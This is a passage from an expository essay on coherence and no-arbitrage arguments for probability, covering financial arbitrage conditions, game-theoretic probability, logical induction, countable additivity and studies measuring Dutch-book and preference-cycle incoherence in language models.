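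This profit is certain but limited. The strategy holds shares, so it loses money whenever the price falls, and the price can come very close to zero before it recovers. *Exploiting arbitrage requires short selling* (2020) points out that the value of every arbitrage portfolio in this market can fall below zero along the way. A trader with a credit line of $1,000 can be certain of making at most about $465.

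An investor who maximises expected log wealth does best by putting everything into the share and leaving it there. The average log of final wealth is then about 0.52, compared with 0.38 for the best riskless profit. This investor cannot also hold the arbitrage, because the arbitrage makes temporary losses when the share falls, and the investor then has no money to cover them. So an expected-utility maximiser can have a well-defined best plan and be right to pass up a certain profit that it knows about.

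Choulli, Deng and Ma (2012), in *How Non-Arbitrage, Viability and Numéraire Portfolio are Related*, prove more generally that NUPBR holds exactly when investors with well-behaved utility functions have a best portfolio under some probability equivalent to the real one. This probability can be as close to the real one as we like. The existence of such investors is therefore evidence against unlimited profits, but not against arbitrage.

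NUPBR is also less sensitive to the choice of unit of account. *On optimal arbitrage* (2010) finds that the Bessel market has no arbitrage if we measure profits in shares instead of cash. A credit line fixed in dollars is not fixed in shares, so changing the unit changes which strategies are admissible. But having no debt means the same thing in every unit, and dividing everyone's final wealth by the same positive, finite amount cannot make a limited profit unlimited or the reverse.

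Unlimited profits are easier to find as well. People usually expect free lunches to disappear because traders take them and prices adjust, but someone must first work out the trades. *The numeraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models* constructs two shares with the same drift and volatility at every moment, only one of which allows arbitrage, so no general recipe based on drift and volatility can detect arbitrage. When NUPBR fails, however, a trader can construct the profitable strategies from this kind of local information. Omohundro's argument from competition is therefore stronger for unlimited profits than for arbitrage in general.

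### Kardaras's theorem

In a market with a non-negative share price that follows a semimartingale, Kardaras proves that NA1 holds if and only if there is a finitely additive probability Q with three properties:

1. Q gives probability zero to every event with reference probability zero.
2. There is a sequence of stopping times, eventually covering the whole trading period under the reference probability, such that Q is countably additive and equivalent to the reference probability up to each of them.
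3. The share price is a local martingale under Q, in a sense adapted to finitely additive probabilities.

Kardaras calls the second property "locally countably additive". In the Bessel market, we can stop the share when it first falls to 1/n. Up to that time, Q is an ordinary probability under which the share has no upward push. Without the push, the share has a 32% chance of reaching zero during the period, so for every n, Q assigns a probability of at least 32% to the share falling to 1/n. But every actual price path stays above some 1/n, so the 32% belongs to no outcome, and the other 68% is the price of the ticket that always pays. The 32% is like the missing half in the example of the share that must eventually jump.

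Q is countably additive over the whole period exactly when the probability it assigns to the stopping times covering that period tends to 1. In the Bessel market, this probability tends to 0.68. Kardaras also shows that the stronger condition, NFLVR, holds exactly when there is a finitely additive probability, with a countably additive part equivalent to the reference probability, under which no bettor's expected final wealth exceeds their starting wealth. No such probability exists in the Bessel market, because a bettor there can turn $1 into $1.46 for certain.

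An agent that only avoids giving away unlimited profits therefore has prices that fit countably additive beliefs at each stage, but perhaps not over the whole period. For its prices to fit such beliefs over the whole period, the agent must also avoid giving away limited profits.

### Testing a forecaster by betting

All of this depends on a reference probability, which the game-theoretic probability of Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk does not need. In each round of the game, Forecaster announces prices, Sceptic bets at those prices, and Reality decides the outcome. Sceptic starts with $1 and must never risk going into debt. *Predictions as statements and decisions* explains that we may reject the forecasts as false if Sceptic ends up with a very large amount.

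*The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) uses the game to define expected values. The upper expectation of a payoff is the smallest starting capital that Sceptic can turn into that payoff or more, whatever Reality does. The upper probability of an event is the upper expectation of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The idea goes back to the French mathematician Jean Ville. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) restates his result that for any event of probability zero, there is a betting strategy whose wealth grows to infinity if the event happens.

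If Forecaster offers even odds on every flip, then the proportion of heads must converge to ½ or Sceptic can become infinitely rich. Sceptic can do this by estimating the bias from past flips and betting accordingly. If the proportion keeps straying from ½ by some fixed amount, Sceptic's wealth eventually reaches any given level, though it might fall in between. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) gives a way to protect the gains. Each time the money in play exceeds $2, Sceptic sets a dollar aside for good and continues with the rest, so the savings grow without limit.

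In this theory, whether a forecaster is exploitable depends on what happens. An agent that always quotes even odds on a coin fails the test if 40% of tosses land heads and may pass if 50% do. The test doesn't require specifying the coin's true chances, so two people who disagree about them can still agree on how much Sceptic has won.

Sceptic's capital also measures how badly Forecaster has done after any finite number of rounds. But if Forecaster later improves, Sceptic may lose the winnings, and with them the evidence of the earlier errors. Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues warn in *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability* (2010) that reporting Sceptic's highest capital so far would exaggerate the evidence. They show that Sceptic can give up a fraction of the capital to insure against losing most of it.

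A forecaster who knows how Sceptic will bet can avoid losing without knowing anything about the coin. *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* requires Sceptic to announce in advance how many tickets to buy at each price p between 0 and 1, with negative numbers for sales, and requires this number to change continuously with p. If the number is zero at some price, Forecaster chooses that price and no bet takes place. Otherwise, by continuity, Sceptic either buys at every price or sells at every price. Forecaster then sets the price at $1 if Sceptic is buying and at $0 if Sceptic is selling, so Sceptic cannot gain. Being unexploitable is therefore evidence of knowledge about the world only when the prices have to withstand many bettors who look for different patterns, rather than one known bettor.

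### Prices for unproved theorems

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) deals with uncertainty about mathematics and requires that no bettor with limited computing power can exploit the prices. Under the ordinary laws of probability, an agent must be as sure of every theorem as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, because a theorem follows from any premises. No reasoner with limited time to think can do this.

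In this model, a reasoner sets a price each day for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow deductive process outputs theorems one after another. Traders see the history of prices and decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

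On each day, a trader's holdings have a value in every possible world that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

If a reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader never stands to lose more than 50 cents for each of the first t days, and afterwards gains 50 cents every day. Similar arguments establish much more about logical inductors:

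- Each sentence's price converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat.
- The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem's price tends to $1.
- Prices can run ahead of proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. The reasoner's price for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" will be close to $1 by day n, once n is large enough, even if running the program on that input takes far longer.
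- The price of a sentence cannot tend to zero unless the theory refutes the sentence. Otherwise a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents and so on, spending no more than a dollar in total. In the worlds where the sentence is true, the trader's wealth would have no limit.

The last result requires the reasoner to be open-minded, which neither coherence nor countable additivity required of the agent that was certain its coin was fair. But the result depends on a broad definition of exploitation. If the sentence is false but the theory cannot refute it, the trader holds shares that never pay out, so a reasoner that cared only about money it could actually lose would have no reason to object to the trades.

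Open-mindedness also leads again to beliefs that are only finitely additive. Suppose a program never halts, but the theory cannot prove this. The limiting price of "the program halts" is positive, yet for each n the price of "the program halts within n steps" tends to zero, since running the program for n steps refutes it. In the limit, the reasoner therefore gives halting a positive probability but gives halting at any particular step probability zero. No trader can exploit this, because no published theorem will ever settle whether the program halts. The limiting prices still extend to a countably additive probability over complete worlds, because the space of those worlds is compact, but in some of these worlds the program halts after a number of steps larger than any ordinary number.

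### How to withstand every efficient trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three procedures.

1. The market maker sets prices against a single trader. It extends Vovk's method from one price to many by using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point where it was. At the resulting prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at zero. Because the algorithm finds these prices approximately, the trader may gain up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to at most a dollar over all days.
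2. The budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than b dollars in any world still open.
3. The trading firm combines all the efficiently computable traders. It gives the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any one of them could make unlimited profits, the firm would too.

Each day, the algorithm sets prices by running the market maker against the trading firm. The firm makes at most a dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

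Traders have to respond continuously to prices, because some sentences are about the prices themselves. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would win at every price. A trader who has to change continuously from buying to selling makes no trade at some price in between. A logical inductor's price for such sentences converges to 50 cents.

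Oesterheld (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. The agent infinitely often tests every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to obtain rewards, and follows those whose promises hold up. Levine suggests using logical induction to predict another agent by pricing a sentence such as "my opponent cooperates", with the price changing as the search for a proof continues. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) proves a similar unexploitability theorem for its own market, and objects that Garrabrant and colleagues' method does not use the structure of quantified statements and is hard to extend beyond formal logic. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical inductors, which rely on methods that have predicted well in the past, with its own aim of estimating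 a quantity by reasoning about it directly.

### How long the errors may last

Suppose the agent offers even odds on the biased coin for a thousand flips and then corrects its prices. A compound bettor will typically have won $556 million by then. The agent still satisfies NA1, because a dollar can grow to at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ dollars over those flips, so the possible profit is limited. It satisfies NFLVR for the same reason that finite markets do. Game-theoretic probability is more useful here, since anyone can reject the forecasts based on the bettor's capital after the thousandth flip.

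Logical induction also allows early mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. A reasoner could sell shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for a cent each for a trillion days and still be a logical inductor. Its prices on any given day may also allow a Dutch book, provided no efficient trader can keep finding such books and profit without limit.

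We also cannot compute in advance how long to wait. Suppose a computer could work out, for every sentence and every price level below $1, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price at or below one of these levels after the corresponding day. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1. But no computer can decide whether every sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, so no computer can work out these days.

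The competitive pressure in Omohundro's argument may bankrupt an agent with limited funds long before its prices converge. If the agent survives, that suggests its early prices were good enough for the bettors it happened to meet, but the logical induction criterion does not require good early prices. Developers who proved that a machine is a logical inductor would therefore still not know whether its beliefs will be accurate this year.

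## Machines with finite observations and finite tests

Any machine people build will make finitely many bets before it stops running, and the finite theorem covers that case. So a machine might never lose money because its beliefs are merely finitely additive rather than countably additive. A stronger version of this argument allows the bets to continue forever. If finitely many yes-or-no observations are enough to settle each bet, a machine with coherent prices automatically satisfies countable additivity for the events it bets on.

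### Settling every bet with yes-or-no observations

Suppose a machine records an endless sequence of observations, each 0 or 1. Every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is a possible outcome. An event is testable if, for some fixed number k, the first k observations always determine whether it happens. For example, "at least three of the first ten observations are 1" is testable with k = 10, but no finite number of observations can determine whether infinitely many are 1.

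Any finitely additive probability on the testable events extends to exactly one countably additive probability on all events we can build from them by countably many uses of "and", "or" and "not". The main step is to show that the union of infinitely many mutually exclusive, non-empty testable events is never testable. Suppose the union of such events A₁, A₂, A₃, … were a testable event A. Let Bₙ be A with A₁, …, Aₙ removed. Each Bₙ is testable and non-empty, and each contains the next.

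1. Call a finite string of digits live if, for every n, some outcome that starts with the string lies in Bₙ. The empty string is live because no Bₙ is empty.
2. We can always add a digit to a live string and keep it live. If adding 0 failed for some Bₘ and adding 1 failed for some Bₙ, both would fail for the smaller of the two sets, so the original string would not have been live.
3. Start with the empty string and keep adding digits that leave it live. This gives an infinite sequence ω.
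4. For each n, there is some k such that the first k digits decide whether an outcome lies in Bₙ. The first k digits of ω form a live string, so some outcome that starts with them lies in Bₙ, and therefore ω does too.

So ω belongs to A but to none of the events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, which contradicts the assumption that their union is A. Finite additivity therefore already implies countable additivity on the testable events. Carathéodory's extension theorem then guarantees that the extension exists and is unique.

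These steps rely on compactness, which the finite proof also used to find the shortest arrow. Compactness rules out the Dutch book with infinitely many tickets, because that book requires infinitely many exclusive events that together make up an event with its own price.

The extension is unique only among countably additive probabilities. The merely finitely additive probability that fitted the mispriced coin differs from the countably additive extension only on events that no finite record can settle. Compactness also does not correct wrong prices, such as even odds on a biased coin.

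### Unlimited readings, "never" and unlimited payoffs

Step 2 fails if a single observation can have infinitely many values. Suppose the machine reads a whole number, and let Bₙ be the event that the number is above n. The empty string is live, but no reading is, because a reading of n is not in Bₙ. One observation settles a ticket on any number, and the agent with uniform beliefs can again be exploited with the infinite book. But real sensors have limited ranges. A 64-bit register has about 18 quintillion possible values, and we can treat its contents as 64 yes-or-no observations.

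The machine's tests could also be "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on. Each ticket is then testable and the theorem applies, but the countably additive extension of the uniform beliefs assigns probability 1 to all the answers being no. The agent knows this cannot happen, since some number must come up. The theorem restores countable additivity by allowing an extra outcome in which all the answers are no, as we could for the share that must eventually jump.

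Bets that something will never happen are a different exception. A record of observations can refute "this program never halts" but cannot confirm it. Suppose a machine's price for "the program does not halt within n steps" falls towards 30 cents as n grows. Countable additivity requires a price of 30 cents for "never halts", while finite additivity allows any price from zero to 30 cents. No bettor can collect on the difference, because a ticket on "never halts" cannot pay out. The difference could still affect the machine's choices, such as whether to choose a plan that works only if the program runs forever.

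Unbounded payoffs also involve "never". The $4 token pays a dollar for every toss until the first head, so finitely many tosses settle its value unless the coin never lands heads. Every unbounded bet on yes-or-no observations likewise has some sequence of observations that never settles it. If every sequence eventually settled the bet, some fixed number N of observations would always be enough. Otherwise, by the argument above, the events "still unsettled after n observations" would share an outcome, and that outcome would never settle the bet. But a bet that N observations always settle has at most 2^N different payoffs, so it is bounded.

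### Finite markets with weaker and weaker guarantees

A machine that makes finitely many bets is not necessarily safe, because the finite theorem rules out an exact arbitrage but does not limit how close a bettor can come to one. In the lottery market, where each bet sets one whole number against the next, a pricing measure for the first N bets must give the numbers from 1 to N + 1 equal probabilities. A ticket that pays a dollar if the number 1 is drawn therefore cannot be worth more than 1/(N + 1) dollars, and a bettor can build one at that price by scaling down the trades described earlier. The ticket pays out with probability ½.

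| Bets available | Price of a $1 ticket on the number 1 | Bettor risks | Bettor has a ½ chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 cent | 10 cents | $10 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 cents | 1 cent | $100 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001 cents | 0.1 cents | $1,000 |

Each row describes a finite market with no arbitrage and an equivalent, countably additive pricing measure. An agent that offered a million such bets would pass the finite theorem's test and still give away a large amount of money.

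Yuri Kabanov and Dmitry Kramkov introduced the large financial market, a sequence of ordinary markets with more and more assets. Cuchiero and colleagues define an asymptotic arbitrage of the first kind as a sequence of trades, each in one of the ordinary markets. Along the sequence, the largest possible loss shrinks to zero, and the gain exceeds an amount that grows without limit, with a chance that stays above some fixed level. The trades in the table qualify, with a fixed chance of ½. Cuchiero and colleagues prove that excluding these sequences is the same as excluding unlimited profit from a limited stake in the large market.

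Their earlier example, with even odds on propositions that are more and more likely to be true, is exploitable in a different way. The bettor's profit is limited, but the chance of winning it tends to 1, which makes it an asymptotic arbitrage of the second kind. Each finite market in the sequence still has a pricing measure, but that measure moves further and further from the actual probabilities. If a proposition has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, the measure has to multiply that chance by 500,000 to reach ½.

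The large-market theorem of Cuchiero and colleagues excludes both examples because its set of portfolios also includes limits of portfolios under a shared credit line. Two portfolios count as close if trading the difference between them, with bounded holdings, is very unlikely to produce more than a small gain or loss. The theorem requires that there be no asymptotic arbitrage of the first kind and no ordinary arbitrage among the enlarged set of portfolios.

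When both parts hold, the theorem gives a single probability Q for all the finite markets. Under Q, a bettor who starts with $1 and never goes into debt has at most a 1/m chance of finishing with $m or more, however many bets are available. Since Q is equivalent to the reference probability, the chance under the reference probability also tends to zero as m grows, at a rate that does not depend on the number of bets. In the lottery market, by contrast, that chance is ½ for every m up to N + 1.

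The conclusion is slightly weaker than for finitely many assets, where the theorem guarantees an equivalent probability that makes every price a sigma-martingale. Cuchiero and colleagues construct a large market that satisfies their condition but has no such probability.

The infinite theorem is useful to someone testing a machine because it concerns scale. Finding no arbitrage among a hundred bets does not show what a bettor could do with a million bets of the same kind.

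### What a finite test cannot detect

Tests of real AI systems are finite, and no finite test can distinguish countably additive beliefs from merely finitely additive ones. Suppose a system has priced n events. These events divide the possible outcomes into at most 2ⁿ cells. If the prices are coherent, they match some assignment of probabilities to the cells. We can pick one outcome from each cell and give it the cell's whole probability. The result is countably additive because only finitely many outcomes have positive probability. If a cell with positive probability contains infinitely many outcomes, we could instead spread its probability over them in a merely finitely additive way without changing any price.

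A system that gives away tickets on each of the first million whole numbers might have uniform beliefs over all whole numbers, or it might be sure that the number is 1,000,001. Experiments can still test finite requirements, such as whether prices are coherent and whether preferences form cycles.

### Goldstein's argument from next-word prediction

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models cannot meet even these finite requirements because of how they produce answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, then either picks the most likely one or draws one at random. Goldstein assumes that these probabilities are consistent with what the words mean, so that a model's answers to related questions reflect the same underlying hypotheses.

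Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and the model divides its probability among three views of how likely they are:

| Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. But if we ask about each event in a separate conversation and take the model's likeliest answer, we get 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". The last answer is 30% because the second and third views agree on it. In a betting game with tickets that pay $100 if the event happens, the model buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells one on "A or B" for $30. The payoffs cancel, so the model loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty would average the three views and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which is coherent.

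The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose a model gives weight 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a weight of 0.6, so a bettor can charge it a small fee for every swap. If the model draws a ranking at random for each answer, two different rankings are enough to produce a cycle.

These failures are not as inevitable as the paper's title suggests. The first example works only if no single view has half of the weight and the views happen to agree and disagree on the right questions. Goldstein argues that training on text by many authors pushes models towards this kind of uncertainty. But a model that works out an average before it answers could put nearly all its probability on "21%".

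Goldstein also accepts that the argument does not apply within a single conversation, where a model can see its earlier answers and make the next one fit them. We might then say that each conversation has its own agent, while the underlying model is not an agent. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. That would work only if the system traded in separate conversations without a shared record, and a system that managed its own money would have a strong reason to keep such a record.

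### Do models' preferences form cycles?

*Utility Engineering* tested 23 models, 18 of them open-source, on 500 short descriptions of outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot. The researchers asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, presenting each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option. They fitted a statistical model to the answers, giving each outcome an average utility and its own variance. Preference cycles became rare in the largest models, and the utility of a gamble moved closer to the expected utility of its prizes as models grew. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

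The study measured stated preferences and did not offer the models any trades. Even a low rate of cycles would not protect the models from a bettor who looked for cycles, because a money pump needs only one. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a cycle rate of 0.1% would leave about 20,000 cycles.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that the remaining inconsistencies are noise around a single ranking. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, using four wordings and both orders. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if a model chooses X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. In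 nearly all cases, the models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, and they remained inconsistent when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

This is weaker evidence against *Utility Engineering* than Chawla and colleagues imply. They say its model must obey the rule, but a model can break the rule if utility varies more for some outcomes than for others. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only Z's utility varies, with a standard deviation of 4. X then beats Y every time but beats Z only 69% of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is a single ranking.

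Cycles in a model's most frequent choices are harder to explain away. One of the seven models, GPT-OSS 20B, most often chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues' alternative is close to Goldstein's picture, in which several consistent rankings produce cycles when combined. The effective number of rankings varied from 1 to almost 5 across models and tasks. For Gemma 4 31B, it was only one for moral dilemmas, populations and half-lives, but about three for jokes. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) also found that a mixture of transitive rankings usually described its ten Llama models better than the alternative it tested. Most of the models' choices between gambles were consistent with transitivity, and the exceptions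 all came from versions tuned for chat or instruction following.

### Dutch books across conversations

According to *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick and colleagues observed in 2025 that a bettor could turn language models' inconsistent probabilities and preferences directly into Dutch books and money pumps. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured the potential profits from Dutch books. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's past 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and they asked about each event in a separate session. They computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.

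In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes 1.1 cents whatever happens. That was an unusually bad set of answers. On average, the guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Nobody traded with the models, so these profits measure how inconsistent their prices were.

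Andrews and Sarkar gave the bettor more possible bets by adding questions about two stocks at once, and the bettor's guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by about 0.24 cents per dollar. Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that a phone battery was at 70%, also made the answers less coherent. Adding an uninformed guess of 70% had one of the largest effects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models' choices can be coherent about the economic content of a decision and still be affected by irrelevant features of its presentation.

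When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, as Goldstein's reply about single conversations would predict. But when they repeated each separate question five times, 95% of the questions got the same answer every time. Goldstein's example needs questions on which every answer has a probability below one half, and five random draws on such a question would all agree less than about 6% of the time. So this model's incoherence seems to have some other cause.

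*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also compares separate chats with a single chat, using forecasting questions about real events. In a wider set of tests, models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated without reasoning first. When they could reason and run code, they did far better and could closely approximate answers that have no exact formula.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* offers another explanation for incoherence between conversations. Suppose two equally prolific writers produced the training text, and one always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. If the first wrote 60% of the formal text and the second wrote 60% of the casual text, a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one. A bettor can then buy a ticket on the claim for 40 cents in a casual conversation and sell it for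 60 cents in a formal one. More training data of the same kind would not close this gap, because the predictor is already perfect.

The paper tested four small models with 600 groups of related statements, and read the prices from the probabilities that the models gave to answers such as "yes" and "true". It compared questions within one format and across two formats, one in Russian and one in English:

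| Guaranteed profit per dollar staked | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one format (median) | 2.4 cents | 0 | 0.01 cents | 1.9 cents |
| Across the two formats (mean) | 15.1 cents | 2.1 cents | 6.4 cents | 7.0 cents |

The largest Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but on mountain heights and river lengths, the median profit from bets involving negations or rewordings was over 40 cents, close to the maximum of 50.

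The paper then describes training the smallest model to reduce a simulated bettor's profits. In the first experiment, two of the four runs became coherent but less accurate, and their answers to simple chains of reasoning became no better than guessing. Some answers settled at 50% for every statement, which left no inconsistency between a statement and its negation for a bettor to exploit. Others became extreme and consistent but unrelated to the facts.

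Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities mostly fixed this. Over ten runs, the median profit from pairing a statement with its negation was 0.15 cents per dollar, compared with 28 cents for models trained only on the task. Accuracy on new facts was about the same. But the mean profit across formats fell only from 11.6 cents to 4.1, so a bettor who could choose the language of the question would still have made money.

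## Agents that leave some bets unpriced

The language models in these tests gave one number for each event, and the simulated bettor could buy or sell bets at that price. Professional traders rarely agree to such terms. A currency booth, for example, buys euros for less than it sells them for. An agent with separate buying and selling prices can also be unexploitable, even though it has no single probability for each event and does not rank every pair of options.

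### A buying price and a selling price

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are standing for election and exactly one will win. An agent will pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A wins, and will sell one for 40 cents or more. It will buy the same kind of ticket on B for up to 30 cents and sell one for 50 cents or more. It declines to trade either ticket at prices between its buying and selling limits.

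A bettor can still combine these trades and scale them up, but cannot reverse them, because a ticket on A costs the bettor 40 cents and sells for only 20. Berti and colleagues state their theorems for this one-sided case. A pricing measure now only has to give every available trade an expected gain of at most zero for the bettor. The original condition, an expected gain of exactly zero, returns when the bettor can take either side. For this agent, the requirement is that

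0.2 ≤ P(A) ≤ 0.4 and 0.3 ≤ P(B) ≤ 0.5.

The probabilities consistent with the agent's prices for A and B also give a range for C, from 0.1 to 0.5. Selling a ticket on A for 40 cents and one on B for 50 leaves the agent in the same position as buying a ticket on C for 10 cents. Buying the two tickets instead, for 20 and 30 cents, is equivalent to selling a ticket on C for 50. If the agent offered tickets on C for 8 cents, a bettor could buy one ticket on each candidate for 98 cents in total and collect a dollar. The agent may choose prices for C that are closer together than 10 and 50 cents, but it does not need to in order to avoid exploitation.

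A list of price ranges can leave out part of what the agent thinks. Suppose the agent will also swap a ticket on B for a ticket on A plus 10 cents, in either direction. Then the remaining probabilities all make B exactly ten percentage points more likely than A. The agent has an exact price for the difference between the two tickets but not for either ticket alone.

With infinitely many outcomes, the set of probabilities that fit an agent's prices can include both countably additive and merely finitely additive ones. For example, an agent might sell a ticket on any whole number for a cent but accept one only for free. The uniform lottery fits these prices, and so does an ordinary lottery over the first thousand numbers. The Dutch book with infinitely many tickets fails against this agent because the first hundred tickets already cost a dollar, which is the most the buyer can win. In the extreme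 case, an agent could refuse to pay anything for a ticket or to sell one for less than a dollar. Every probability fits its prices, and nobody can exploit it because it never risks anything.

Prices also depend on how much the agent values money in each outcome. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, therefore represents the agent's preferences by a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. A lottery's lower and upper expected utilities are the smallest and largest values that any pair gives it. To prove this, Nau drops completeness from the usual axioms and strengthens the axiom that a prize is worth the same in every state, because the usual version is too weak when the agent leaves some options unranked.

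### Adding one more price

An agent with coherent prices can always price another bet and stay coherent. If it buys and sells its existing bets at single prices and the new bet has bounded payoffs, any price in de Finetti's interval keeps it coherent.

Suppose the agent picks a price x in this interval, and a bettor finds a Dutch book that wins at least some positive amount ε in every outcome. The old prices were coherent, so the book must include the new bet. If the bettor sells one unit of it for x, that money and the rest of the book must together cover the payout and leave at least ε. The bettor could therefore spend x − ε on a combination of the old bets that always pays at least as much as the new one. The upper end of the interval is the lowest price of any such combination, so x would lie outside the interval. The same argument in reverse covers a bettor who buys the new bet. A Dutch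 book contains only finitely many bets, so the agent can keep adding prices this way without creating a Dutch book, even in the limit.

Schervish and colleagues prove a general version of this theorem for unbounded payoffs and for conditional bets, which return the stake if some condition fails. An agent could even give the token that pays a dollar per toss an infinite price, meaning it would buy the token at any finite price. A coherent agent can therefore always price everything and remain coherent, although the only probabilities that fit all its prices may be merely finitely additive.

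### An asset with no safe price

An agent sometimes cannot add a price without allowing arbitrage. Suppose the impossible events are exactly the finite sets of whole numbers, and the agent will buy or sell a ticket on any one number at a price of zero. These prices allow no arbitrage, because any finite combination of tickets pays out only on a finite set. But the agent cannot then price the asset that pays 1/n dollars if the number n comes up without allowing arbitrage.

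If the price is one cent, a bettor can sell the asset to the agent. The bettor gains if the number is above 100 and loses only if it is below 100, which counts as impossible. The bettor can cover those losses with free tickets on the first 99 numbers. The same strategy works against any other positive price. A price of zero is coherent, but the bettor can then take the asset for nothing and gain whatever number comes up. A negative price is worse for the agent, so every price creates an arbitrage.

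The difficulty comes from the list of events the agent considers impossible. For any positive amount, such as a cent, the asset pays more than that amount on only finitely many numbers, so the agent considers such a payoff impossible. Yet the asset is certain to pay something. No countably additive reference probability could produce this list, because the union of a sequence of events with probability zero also has probability zero.

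The agent can resolve the conflict with two prices. It can accept the asset as a gift and sell it for any positive amount, however small, without allowing an arbitrage, but it cannot use the same price for both. By the agent's own standards, the difference matters little. Someone who took a million units for nothing would collect more than a cent only if the number was below 100 million, and the agent is certain that it is not. If the number comes from an ordinary random process, the gift may be valuable, but then the agent's main mistake is its belief about the process.

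A missing price can also be a sign of a large loss. Suppose the agent in Schachermayer's lottery market adds a ticket that pays a dollar on the number 1. If the agent will buy the ticket for a cent, a bettor can combine existing bets to make one for a tenth of a cent, sell it to the agent and keep the difference. With enough bets, the same trade works at any positive price. If the price is zero, the agent gives away a ticket that has an even chance of paying a dollar.

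So this ticket has no arbitrage-free price either, but refusing to price it does not help much here because a bettor can already build it very cheaply. Kreps's stricter condition rules out this market. When that condition holds, the agent can price any bounded bet at its expected value under a pricing measure without creating an arbitrage.

### Swapping across a gap

The agent that neither buys nor sells a ticket on A at 30 cents has a preferential gap between the ticket and the money. This differs from indifference because an indifferent agent would prefer 31 cents to the ticket, while this agent has no preference between those either. Completeness, the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, rules out such gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that philosophers have defended sets of probabilities and incomplete preferences with similar arguments, since sets of probabilities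 lead to incomplete preferences.

According to the same paper, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes the most extensive case for completeness. Gustafsson offers a money pump against agents with gaps in their preferences, then uses completeness as a premise in the arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence. If the money pump for completeness fails, those arguments lose that premise.

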